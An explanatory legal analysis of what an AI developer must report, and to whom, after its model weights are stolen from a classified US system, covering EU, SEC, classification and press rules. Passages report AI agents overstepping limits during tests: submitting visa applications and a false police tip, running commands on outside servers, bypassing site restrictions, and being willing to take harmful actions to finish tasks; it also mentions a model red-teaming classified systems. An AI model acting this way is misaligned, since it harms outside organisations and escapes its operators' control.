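Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The developer has a reasonable case that this exclusion covers the theft. The words "in so far" suggest that the exclusion applies to each use separately, so the agency's deployment could be outside the Act even though the developer sells the same model to European banks. The exclusion applies regardless of what kind of organisation carries out the activity, so it can protect a private contractor. The installation that the thieves robbed was also never on the European market.

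The AI Office could reply that Article 2(3) excludes systems, which the Act treats separately from the underlying models that Article 55 regulates, and that the developer has put this model on the European market. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act), a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act. The stolen file also serves European customers, and a thief who uses it against a German hospital is equally dangerous wherever he got it.

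The developer might also cite the first part of Article 2(3), which preserves member states' powers over national security, but this argument is weaker. In *Schrems II*, its 2020 judgment on transfers of personal data to the United States, the EU's Court of Justice held that the similar reservation in the EU treaty concerns only member states. To invoke American national security, the developer would have to rely on the exclusion for defence uses, which does not mention any particular country.

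The exclusion probably doesn't cover the standard release, because the report concerns a model the developer sells in Europe. It is much more likely to cover a version that the developer adapted on the agency's data and supplied to nobody else. Selling the model commercially helps the developer resist classification of the weights, but makes it harder to claim this exclusion.

#### The flaw has its own deadline

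The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, could require a report even sooner. Its reporting rules were due to apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a designated national response team within 24 hours, and fuller details within 72 hours. If one of the ten customers that run the serving software themselves is in the EU, the developer probably has this duty, and the law does not require the attack to have happened in Europe.

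The act excludes products designed specifically to process classified information, but this exclusion does not cover the ordinary serving software. The act also does not require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm the essential security interests of member states, but it has no equivalent protection for the United States. The developer could send European authorities a description of the flaw once the agency had confirmed that the description was unclassified, but saying that attackers were using the flaw would reveal a classified fact.

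#### When nobody can obey both laws

A developer may therefore have to break American law to file the reports that European law requires. In Europe the company risks a fine, while in the United States its employees risk prison and it could lose its facility clearance. Almost any company in this position will obey the American rule and then need to limit the damage in Europe.

Courts have dealt with similar conflicts over bank secrecy. In 1958 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a Swiss company that had failed to hand over a bank's records because Swiss authorities had forbidden it. The court held that a judge should not have dismissed the company's case for this, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. That ruling does not bind the European Commission, but the Commission must set proportionate fines, so a developer that could prove it had asked for permission to disclose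 would have a good argument for a small fine.

The developer should first ask the agency to have the US government inform the Commission. The United States and the EU have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, so the two governments can share information that the developer may not disclose. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements but does not permit a company to disclose classified US information.

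If the US government refuses, the developer can still send the AI Office its customer notice on the day customers receive it. The AI Office may then ask whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The developer can decline to answer, though it risks a fine, and can cite legal restrictions if the agency agrees to that wording. It must not answer no, because the Commission can fine companies for giving it false information, and officials would remember the lie if the theft became public.

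### What listed companies must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect. It is due four business days after the company decides the incident is material, and the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

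Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. The theft of a leading model would usually be material if the model earns most of the company's income, though investors might care less if a better one was about to replace it. The people who normally decide what is material, such as the finance chief and outside lawyers, may not be allowed to know about the theft. In the example case, the cleared chief executive would have to decide with the cleared lawyer's help. If she decides on 6 January that the theft is material, the filing is due on 12 January.

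The developer could argue that the rule does not apply to it. The rule covers incidents on information systems that the company owns or uses, and the thieves copied the weights from a region that the cloud provider owns and the agency uses. That argument is weaker if the developer's engineers maintain the software there. The cloud provider has a clearer connection to the system, but one stolen copy of another company's model is unlikely to be material to a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft.

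The rule applies only to companies that report to the SEC. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to comply after going public. Press reports since late 2025 have said both are preparing to go public, but neither seems to have done so by early October 2026.

#### The Attorney General's delay

A company may postpone the filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the due date, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 more if the risk is to national security. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs an exemption from the SEC.

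Companies usually apply for a delay through the FBI, which expects them to make contact as soon as they decide that an incident is material. Under the Justice Department's 2023 guidelines, the risk must come from the disclosure itself, because a serious attack can be safe to announce. The guidelines also cover disclosures that could expose a confidential source. The agency in the example case could itself raise this risk with the department, which would help because the developer may know little about the source.

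AT&T was the first company known to have used the procedure. On 19 April 2024 it learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. The stolen records covered calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers over several months of 2022. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim. Bloomberg later reported that the FBI feared the records could expose its agents' contacts with informants, which may help explain the delay.

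AT&T could announce the theft once the danger had passed, because the fact of the theft was not classified. The example developer might reach the end of its last extension, on 12 May, and still be forbidden to disclose the incident.

#### Rule 0-6 and the visible gap

An older SEC rule, Rule 0-6, forbids companies to include classified information in their filings. When the SEC adopted Item 1.05 in 2023, it told companies to follow Rule 0-6 if the details of an incident were classified. The company must show the text to the agency responsible for classification before filing. If it leaves something out, it must also file that agency's written statement that the information is classified or that a decision is pending.

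This works well for a single paragraph in a long annual report, but it is awkward for an Item 1.05 filing, which exists only to announce an incident. An agency's statement that it has classified the details would reveal to every reader that the company had suffered a serious breach involving government secrets. Rule 0-6 does not cover cases where the statement itself would reveal the secret. The developer should therefore apply for the Attorney General's delay first, and ask the agency to work out with the SEC what happens when the delay ends.

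If the company files nothing, investors may not notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 publicly recorded AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies responsible. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half the incidents were of a type that the company had not disclosed as a risk before or after. Most of the incidents were not security breaches, so the figures don't predict how a company would handle stolen weights, but they do show that readers can infer little from a company's silence.

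Annual and quarterly reports create another difficulty because they must describe the company's main risks. A statement that someone "could" steal its weights becomes misleading once the company knows that someone has. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Rule 0-6 excuses leaving out classified facts but does not clearly excuse a half-truth about them. Rewriting the statement after the theft could also hint that a theft had occurred. A better approach is for the company to say in every report, from the start, that attacks on it and its customers have sometimes succeeded and that the law may prevent it from describing some of them.

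#### Private funding rounds

A developer without listed shares files no Form 8-K, but fraud law still applies when it sells shares privately. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a half-truth can breach the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, but pure silence does not. New investors often ask a company to confirm in the contract that it has had no serious security breach. After a classified breach, the developer could not truthfully confirm this and would not be allowed to explain why. It should postpone the sale if it can, and agree with the agency on what to tell investors about the delay.

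Existing private investors may also have a contractual right to regular information. The developer can still give them its accounts and forecasts, but a forecast that suddenly omits revenue from the agency could reveal the link to the theft.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The developer can report incidents to the federal government through classified channels without breaching secrecy. Under the rules for cleared contractors, it must promptly report suspected espionage to the FBI and any loss of classified information to DCSA, the agency that supervises contractors' security. Contractors that work for the War Department must also immediately report cyber incidents on classified systems.

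The more recent demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Trump set up in October 2026. Anthropic had told officials that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, none of which the department processed. One of its models had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 9 October the Force's leaders responded with a statement telling Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public, and all companies to "immediately report incidents" involving their models. They called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

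The statement's legal force is doubtful because it cited no statute or regulation and named no penalty. The September accord was also voluntary. A week after the statement, the Force's first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stan. On 17 October its chair, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, MeriTalk reported. A court would therefore probably treat the statement as a request. Companies have good reason to comply anyway, because the Force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon official Emil Michael, whose agencies can investigate them or take away their contracts.

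Whatever weight the statement carries, it does not declassify anything, so the developer's staff still may not announce the theft. The developer also cannot take the classified details to the Force on its own, because the contractor rules forbid it to pass one agency's classified information to another without the first agency's authorisation. It should ask the defence agency to inform the Force, and keep a record of the request in case anyone later accuses it of "delayed notification", which the government said in the statement it would not tolerate.

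Michael has the job of building a reporting system that warns the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. It is unclear from Stan's account whether the system will accept classified reports. If it doesn't, the thefts that matter most to the Pentagon could not be reported through it. Michael is well placed to add a classified channel because his department runs the networks concerned. The Force's recommendations are due by early or mid-February 2027, depending on whether its 120 days run from Trump's announcement or from the adoption of its charter.

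In the latest federal enforcement step, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits and advise on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance. The National Law Review's (2026) description mentions no new duty to report incidents, but it lists the FBI and the department's National Security Division among the participants. Both would be natural contacts for a developer asking the department to delay a Form 8-K.

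### Reports due in the example case

The table assumes that the developer is listed, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has at least one self-hosting customer in the EU. It also assumes the agency has confirmed that the technical description of the flaw is unclassified but releases nothing about the theft. The entries for March apply only if the hospital attack happens.

| Date in 2027 | Recipient | What triggers the report | What the developer can send |
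|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | FBI and DCSA | Suspected espionage, or a compromise of classified information or systems | The full facts, through classified channels |
| 4 January | Super Intelligence Force | Its demand for immediate reports | Nothing directly; it asks the defence agency to pass the facts on |
| 7 January | EU cybersecurity agency and national response team | 24 hours after learning that attackers have used the flaw; fuller details due on 9 January | The flaw and the fix, without saying that anyone has used it |
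| 9 January | EU AI Office | Five days after learning of the exfiltration | The customer notice, once customers have it; the theft only through the US government |
| 12 January | SEC and investors | Four business days after deciding on 6 January that the theft is material | Nothing, if the Attorney General approves a delay |
| 11 February, 13 March and 12 May | SEC and investors | The latest dates on which the first, second and third delays end | Only text that the agency has approved under Rule 0-6 |
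| 4 March | New York and Illinois | 72 hours after learning that the theft led to a death | Probably nothing, unless the agency briefs the states |
| 11 March | EU AI Office | Ten days after learning of a death involving the model | Nothing about the theft or its link to the death |
| 16 March | California | 15 days after discovering that the theft led to a death | Probably nothing, relying on the contract or preemption exception |

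## Making a public statement

Regulators can demand a report, but a company has no legal duty to answer journalists. The developer can choose how much to tell the press about the theft, as long as it discloses nothing classified and does not mislead people who rely on its answer. It can't deny the theft, because customers and investors could sue it for fraud once the truth came out.

| Answer | Legal risk | Practical risk |
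|---|---|---|
| No reply | Low, unless the theft has made an earlier public claim false | The reporter publishes without the developer's side. |
| "No comment" | The same | Readers take it as a yes if the company usually answers. |
| Refusing to confirm or deny | The same | It sounds evasive, and hints at a government secret if the company has never done it before. |
| A partial statement | Fraud, if the omissions make it misleading; it may also breach the contract | Readers hear a wider assurance than the company gave. |
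| A full statement after a review | Prosecution of the staff responsible, unless the government has declassified the facts | Other people will have told the story first. |

Under American common law, a true statement can be fraudulent if the speaker knows that its omissions make it misleading. A company can also mislead customers because its staff don't share what they know. In July 2020 Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software to charities and schools, told customers that an intruder had not reached bank details or Social Security numbers. Some employees soon learned that the intruder had, but they did not tell the executives responsible for public statements, and customers did not find out until the autumn. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia.

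In the example case, secrecy rules similarly keep the developer's press officers, who have no clearances, from learning what its cleared staff know. If a press officer honestly tells a reporter, "We are not aware of any theft of our weights," the company has made a false statement, because its cleared staff are aware of one.

Reviewing an incident before making a full statement reduces the risk of error. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests. After a longer investigation, Anthropic reported in September that Claude had also tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. In the example case, a review would help the developer understand the theft better but would not give the developer permission to publish.

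### Refusing to confirm or deny

The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" became famous because of the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency's cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes wanted the ship for mining the seabed. After the press uncovered the project in 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of the CIA's efforts to stop editors from publishing the story. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. In 1976 a federal appeals court told the agency to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as it could.

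Executive Order 13526 lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that requested records exist when their existence is itself classified. A private company doesn't need this authority to stay silent, and the order doesn't protect it if it discloses too much.

Refusing to confirm or deny protects a secret only if the speaker also refuses to deny false stories. The US Navy long refused to say whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In 1985 New Zealand, which did not allow nuclear-armed ships into its ports, turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not say that it carried no nuclear weapons. An exception for one ship would have made every later refusal more revealing, so the United States accepted a dispute with an ally instead.

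### When a company stops denying

Suppose that over several years reporters ask the developer about 100 alleged incidents, five of which are real and classified. If the developer denies the 95 false stories and declines to comment on the other five, each refusal confirms a real incident. If it also declines to comment on ten of the false stories, five of its 15 refusals concern real incidents, so a reporter who gets a refusal can infer a one in three chance that the story is true. A reporter learns nothing from a refusal only if the developer declines to comment on all 100 stories.

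Some companies have used this effect deliberately. Reddit, a discussion website, wrote in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter, a secret FBI demand for customer records. It left the sentence out of the next year's report. When users asked why, chief executive Steve Huffman said he had been advised not to say anything either way. Most readers concluded that Reddit had received a secret order.

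A developer can accidentally reveal an incident in the same way. If its website claims that nobody has ever stolen its weights, a theft would make that claim false, and deleting it would be a clue. The developer should date such claims, so that old ones remain true, or not make them.

If the developer never denied anything, false rumours of a theft would go unanswered and could frighten customers and investors. The developer can limit this harm by deciding in advance which subjects it will always discuss. For example, it could always say whether an incident had affected its commercial customers' data, and never comment on reports of stolen weights or attacks on government systems. Reporters would then learn nothing from its refusal to comment on those reports, but the developer could not deny false stories about stolen weights.

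### Approval to release unclassified contract information

A statement that contains nothing classified may still need the government's permission. Many defence contracts include clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's rules for buying goods and services. In its 2016 wording, the clause forbids the contractor to give anyone outside its organisation unclassified information about the contract or a related programme, unless one of these exceptions applies:

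- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already in the public domain.
- The information comes from work that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, which would rarely describe running a model for an agency.

The contractor must apply at least ten business days before the proposed release date, specifying the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause doesn't oblige the contracting officer to reply by that date. Subcontractors have to apply through the main contractor, so a developer working under the cloud provider's contract would have to show the provider its proposed wording, and the provider's staff might guess what had happened.

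If a newspaper has already published the contract's value, the public-domain exception probably lets the developer repeat it. The exception does not cover classified facts, which remain classified after a leak. Breaking the clause is a breach of contract but not, by itself, a crime. The government could respond by ending the contract.

Some AI companies work for the Pentagon under "other transaction" agreements, as OpenAI did in its $200 million deal in 2025. The standard DFARS clauses do not automatically apply to these agreements, so the developer has to check what its own agreement says about public releases. The DD 254 security form may also require a separate review.

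In the example case, it is equally debatable whether the flaw is classified and whether it counts as information about the contract. In the letter asking the agency to confirm that its description of the flaw is unclassified, the developer should also ask for the contracting officer's approval.

### Senator Warner and the Mythos tests

On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim and that Anthropic had not responded.

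On 23 June, a US official narrowed the claim, telling AP on condition of anonymity that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours. That did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The tests were part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in critical software with other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, described the testing as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to AP.

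The official's account is much less alarming than Warner's but doesn't entirely contradict it. The official said that finding flaws quickly did not prove that Mythos could get into a system, but did not say that it had failed to get into any. The public can't settle the question, because it has only a senator's summary of a private conversation and an anonymous official's account.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, so Warner could discuss classified systems with far less risk than an Anthropic engineer. Anthropic did not explain its silence. Its staff may have been bound by secrecy agreements, or the company may not have wanted to contradict a senator and the NSA. It did publicly criticise the government that month, when it announced on 12 June that it had been ordered to cut off foreign users. But that order was addressed to Anthropic,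 while the tests concerned the government's own systems.

The government took 12 days to correct the story, and it had its own reason to do so, because Warner had implied that classified government systems were easy to break into. A developer can't count on the same help when the mistake hurts only the developer. If a newspaper wrongly blamed the developer's code for a theft that began with a careless official, the agency might leave the mistake uncorrected.

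### Anthropic's unnamed agencies

Anthropic published its report on further incidents on 9 October 2026. Its models had run commands on outside servers, submitted forms they should not have, and got round restrictions on public data. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, but that Anthropic withheld their names at the request of some of those affected. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reported that the agencies did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems.

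Philadelphia's police department chose to name itself as the recipient of a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to its website for unsolved murders on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the department on 7 October. The police then published their own account shortly before Anthropic's report, "in the interests of full government transparency and accountability", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The department said its systems had flagged the tip as spam before it reached investigators.

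Anthropic, the police and the White House all publicly described the incidents on the same day. Anthropic wrote that they had "minimal real-world impact". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The White House described the incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" suggests intent, but Anthropic thought from the transcript that Claude had been making up example content. Claude's instructions had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

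Anthropic could not keep the other names private for long either. The Insider's Russian article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* identified the State Department's website as the one that received the 20 visa applications.

Nobody has reported that officials classified any of this. The agencies made requests, which Anthropic could lawfully have refused, and Anthropic could tell readers that it was leaving names out and why. A developer whose weights had leaked from a secret system could not be so open, because "we have withheld the customer's name at its request" would suggest that a sensitive customer was involved. It would also have less control over timing, because the agency could announce the theft at any time, while the developer's staff would need permission to reply. The developer should ask the agency for at least a few hours' notice of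 any official statement.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The company put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer from Saudi Arabia, checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. The case became public on 13 October, when the court unsealed the complaint. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations.

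The complaint did not name the company, according to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). But the US Department of Justice named it in the title of a press release, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed the discovery the same day.

Officials called the case a matter of national security, but there is no report that they classified any of it. The ordinary explanation for the 13 days of silence is that publicity would have warned the suspect while OpenAI and the FBI were still gathering evidence. An agency has much the same reason not to tell thieves that it has noticed them. But a criminal investigation usually leads to a public charge or closes. If a foreign state stole the weights, there might never be an arrest, and the facts could stay classified for years.

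OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken "model weights, source code, or customer data". On 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on his computer. Many included discussion of possible trade secrets, and he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, because recorded conversations are not weights, code or customer data, and OpenAI may not have known about the files in October. But a reader could easily have concluded from the statement that the company had lost nothing valuable.

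The statement also makes OpenAI's next one harder to write. If somebody steals weights from a classified system and OpenAI's next denial covers only source code and customer data, readers will notice that it omits the weights.

The government's account changed as well. In October it argued that Alfozan was a "danger to the national security of the United States" (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). Prosecutors later said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage or stolen trade secrets. Judge Alex Tse granted him bail, saying there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now" (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). At that hearing a prosecutor said the government had found trade-secret material on his computer. By early December the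 government wanted him back in custody because of his Saudi ties (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

The public could follow these changes because defence lawyers and a judge questioned the government's account in open court. If a theft were classified and no one was arrested, there would be no such hearing, and the developer could not publish what it knew instead.

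### A journalist's question about the example case

Suppose the developer sends its notice to the 40 customers on Friday 8 January 2027. The following Monday, a reporter emails the press office. Officials have told her that hackers copied the developer's model from a classified Pentagon system. She asks whether this is true and whether it explains Friday's urgent update. She will publish at six that evening.

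| Possible reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "That is false." | It is a lie. |
| "We are not aware of any theft." | The company's cleared staff are aware of one. |
| "We can't discuss classified matters." | It suggests that there is a classified matter to discuss. |
| "Please ask the War Department." | It suggests that she has identified the right customer. |
| "Our engineers found the flaw in our own code." | It is true, but implies that the update has nothing to do with a theft. |
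| "We have found no sign that anyone reached our commercial customers' data." | It may be true, but it suggests that the thieves took something else, unless the developer always answers this question. |

A better reply is "We do not comment on reports of attacks on our systems or our customers' systems, whether or not they are accurate. Our security notices contain all the information we are publishing about updates." This reply reveals nothing if the developer has also given it to false stories. It contains no information about the contract, so it should not need the contracting officer's approval, though the agency should see the wording before any incident.

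The press officer should send this reply as quickly as usual and without consulting the cleared staff. If he normally answers within the hour but takes until five o'clock this time, the reporter may guess that lawyers have been arguing about the wording. He should also send a copy of every such question to the facility security officer. She can then tell the agency that somebody may have leaked classified information, and he learns nothing from forwarding the email.

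If the developer wanted to add something about its work for the agency, the normal ten business days would be far too long. A request submitted on 11 January would allow a release on 26 January at the earliest, because 18 January is a federal holiday. The contracting officer could agree to move faster, but probably not by six o'clock.

The standard reply won't work if the developer has a habit of denying false stories. Its least revealing choice is then probably not to reply, since companies miss reporters' deadlines for many reasons. It can't do this repeatedly, so it should ask the agency that day to make a statement.

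The article may contain mistakes. If the reporter writes that the thieves also took the 40 customers' data, the developer can deny that part, provided it has searched its own servers and always answers questions about customer data. It can't correct a wrong date or agency name. It should send the agency a short list of errors that could lead customers to make bad decisions, and ask an official to correct them publicly.

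## Contesting a refusal to release

When an agency refuses to release a fact about the theft, the developer can contest the refusal without breaking secrecy. It should argue for each fact separately, because its case is stronger for some than for others. In the example case, its chances are best for the technical description of the flaw, lower for the statement that attackers have used it, and lowest for the statement that copying probably occurred.

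### Who may bring a challenge

Section 1.8 of Executive Order 13526 lets "authorized holders" challenge a classification. These are people with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. Contractors' employees qualify. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, confirms that holders outside the classifying agency can also bring challenges. According to ISOO's *Classification Challenges*, anyone who believes in good faith that a classification is wrong is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it.

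The company can also object in its own right. Under eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, a contractor can object on the grounds that information is classified improperly or unnecessarily, that it now belongs at a different level, or that the agency's guidance is missing or inadequate. The last ground fits the example case, because the agency's guide has no entry for stolen weights. Such defects are common. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes a review of nine guides from the Commerce and State departments and a Pentagon research agency, which found all but one deficient in some way. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

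The developer's excluded directors, its press officers and its 40 customers are not authorized holders, so they cannot bring a challenge.

### Asking the official who decided

The contractor rules require the developer to raise the problem with the agency before making a formal challenge. The security officer should find out which official classified the fact and ask them, over a secure channel, which words in the proposed statement would do damage. This takes cleared staff a few hours. The official has no deadline, and could answer within the hour or not at all.

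Asking the official to reconsider is probably the developer's best chance of release, though agencies do not publish how often such queries succeed. The official may have applied a general entry in the classification guide without considering the particular sentence, and can approve a narrower version without admitting a mistake. A request is also easier to grant if it includes the exact wording, the recipients and the date by which they need it.

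The developer should call its letter an inquiry about classification and avoid submitting the text for prepublication review, in which people bound by secrecy agreements show the government their writing before publishing it. The appeals panel described below will not hear challenges about information that has been through this review. People with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence usually sign a second agreement requiring such review, so someone else should draft the notice if possible.

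### A formal challenge

If the official refuses, the developer can send the agency a formal written challenge. ISOO says a challenge need only question why something is classified, but the contractor rules also call for reasons and a proposed remedy. The agency must provide for review by an impartial official or panel. It has 60 days to reply, or to acknowledge the challenge and say when it will reply. If it sends no written answer in that time, the developer can ask for help from the agency that oversees its security, which for defence contractors is in practice DCSA. After 120 days without a response, the developer can go to the appeals panel.

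The agency has to handle challenges separately from public requests for records, so the developer does not wait behind journalists and historians. But some agencies add an internal appeal, and the State Department's review panel has 90 days to decide one, according to the eCFR.

The developer's best argument for releasing the description of the flaw comes from the contractor rules. When a company originates information outside a classified contract, the rules seem to allow its classification only if it both incorporates classified information the company had already received and is owned, produced, commissioned or controlled by the government. The 2006 manual required only one of two similar conditions. The description arguably incorporates no classified information that the developer had already received, but the provision would not apply if the cleared engineers did the work under the contract.

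The developer must keep protecting the information until the agency decides. The government may not punish a contractor for bringing a challenge, and a contractor that suspects retaliation can complain to the Information Security Oversight Office. Retaliation would be hard to prove, though, if the agency chose another supplier when the contract ended.

A challenge that comes too late to help customers can still be useful. Someone other than the official who made the decision reviews it, and the developer gets proof that it sought permission, which could reduce a European fine.

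### The appeals panel and its record

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) has members from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel considers CIA information. The panel needs a majority of the members present to reverse an agency's decision.

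The panel's published rates look encouraging. The figures below come from ISCAP (2019) and ISOO's report for fiscal year 2024.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Classification upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

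These rates are almost useless for predicting the outcome of a request about a recent incident, because they cover requests to declassify existing records, most of them decades old. The 2024 decisions included rulings on papers about Laos in 1961 and Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* lists 2026 rulings on telegrams from 1962 and 1963 and on FBI files that begin in 1950. The case for secrecy is usually much weaker after 50 years than after five days, because sources die and plans become obsolete.

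Formal challenges by people who hold current secrets are a better comparison, but very few are appealed. In fiscal year 2024 the panel received one appeal, from somebody at the National Security Agency. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified. One case cannot establish a success rate, but it suggests that the panel handles challenges faster than its other work, since it received and decided this one within a year. In the same year it decided 14 appeals over old records and had about 1,200 waiting.

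Under the rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges*, the panel will also refuse to hear the developer's appeal, whatever its merits, if the information is the subject of a pending federal lawsuit or has been the subject of a freedom-of-information request or declassification review in the past two years. A reporter who requested the agency's records on the theft could therefore block the developer's appeal without knowing it. The developer must also appeal within 60 days of the agency's final decision or missed deadline.

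If the panel rules for the developer, the agency head has 60 days to ask the president to overrule it, and the information stays classified until the president decides. Under a notice ISOO (2026) issued in August, agencies must update their classification guides to reflect the panel's decisions, so a ruling that flaws in commercial code are unclassified would also help other companies in later incidents.

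### Declassification review

Anyone, cleared or not, can ask an agency to review particular information for declassification. This is the only one of these routes open to an excluded director or a customer. However, the requester has to describe the record well enough for the agency to find it, and neither of them is supposed to know that it exists. A cleared employee could describe it, but would have to do so without disclosing anything classified.

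The agency has a year to decide and 180 days to answer an internal appeal. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that agencies rarely answer within the year. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes more than half of the panel's waiting cases to missed agency deadlines. Under the August notice, the panel can send such a case back and give the agency another year. The agency may also refuse to say whether it has the requested record, and the panel upheld two such refusals by the CIA in 2026.

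A request for review could block a formal challenge because of the two-year rule, so the developer should not file one while a challenge is possible. It could instead complain to ISOO, whose director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. The director's decision can be appealed to the president. A complaint would suit a case in which officials classified a fact for a prohibited reason, such as hiding a mistake. The order sets no deadline for ISOO to act.

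### What the courts have allowed

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ordered Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to hand over his profits from a book about the fall of Saigon and to submit future work to the agency for review. Snepp had promised to submit his writing before publishing it and had not done so. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the court held that he had breached a position of trust and denied the agency the chance to check for harm. Three justices dissented. A cleared engineer who publishes without a required review could likewise lose in court, even if she is right that the material is not classified.

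Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, did submit an article, and sued when the agency censored parts of it. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the CIA could censor properly classified information that its officers had learned at work, but had no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. Judges must satisfy themselves that the agency had good reason to classify the text, but defer to its expertise on the harm publication would cause. After examining the CIA's explanation, the court upheld the censorship. The decision helps the developer with the flaw, if the description really is unclassified. It helps little with the theft, because a judge would probably accept an official's explanation that publicity would endanger a source.

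*Twitter v. Garland* (2023) is the closest precedent, because it concerned a company that wanted to publish facts about itself. In 2014 Twitter drafted a report stating how many national security letters and surveillance court orders it had received. The FBI said the exact figures were classified. Companies could publish only broad ranges, such as 0 to 249. Twitter sued that October, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against it more than eight years later.

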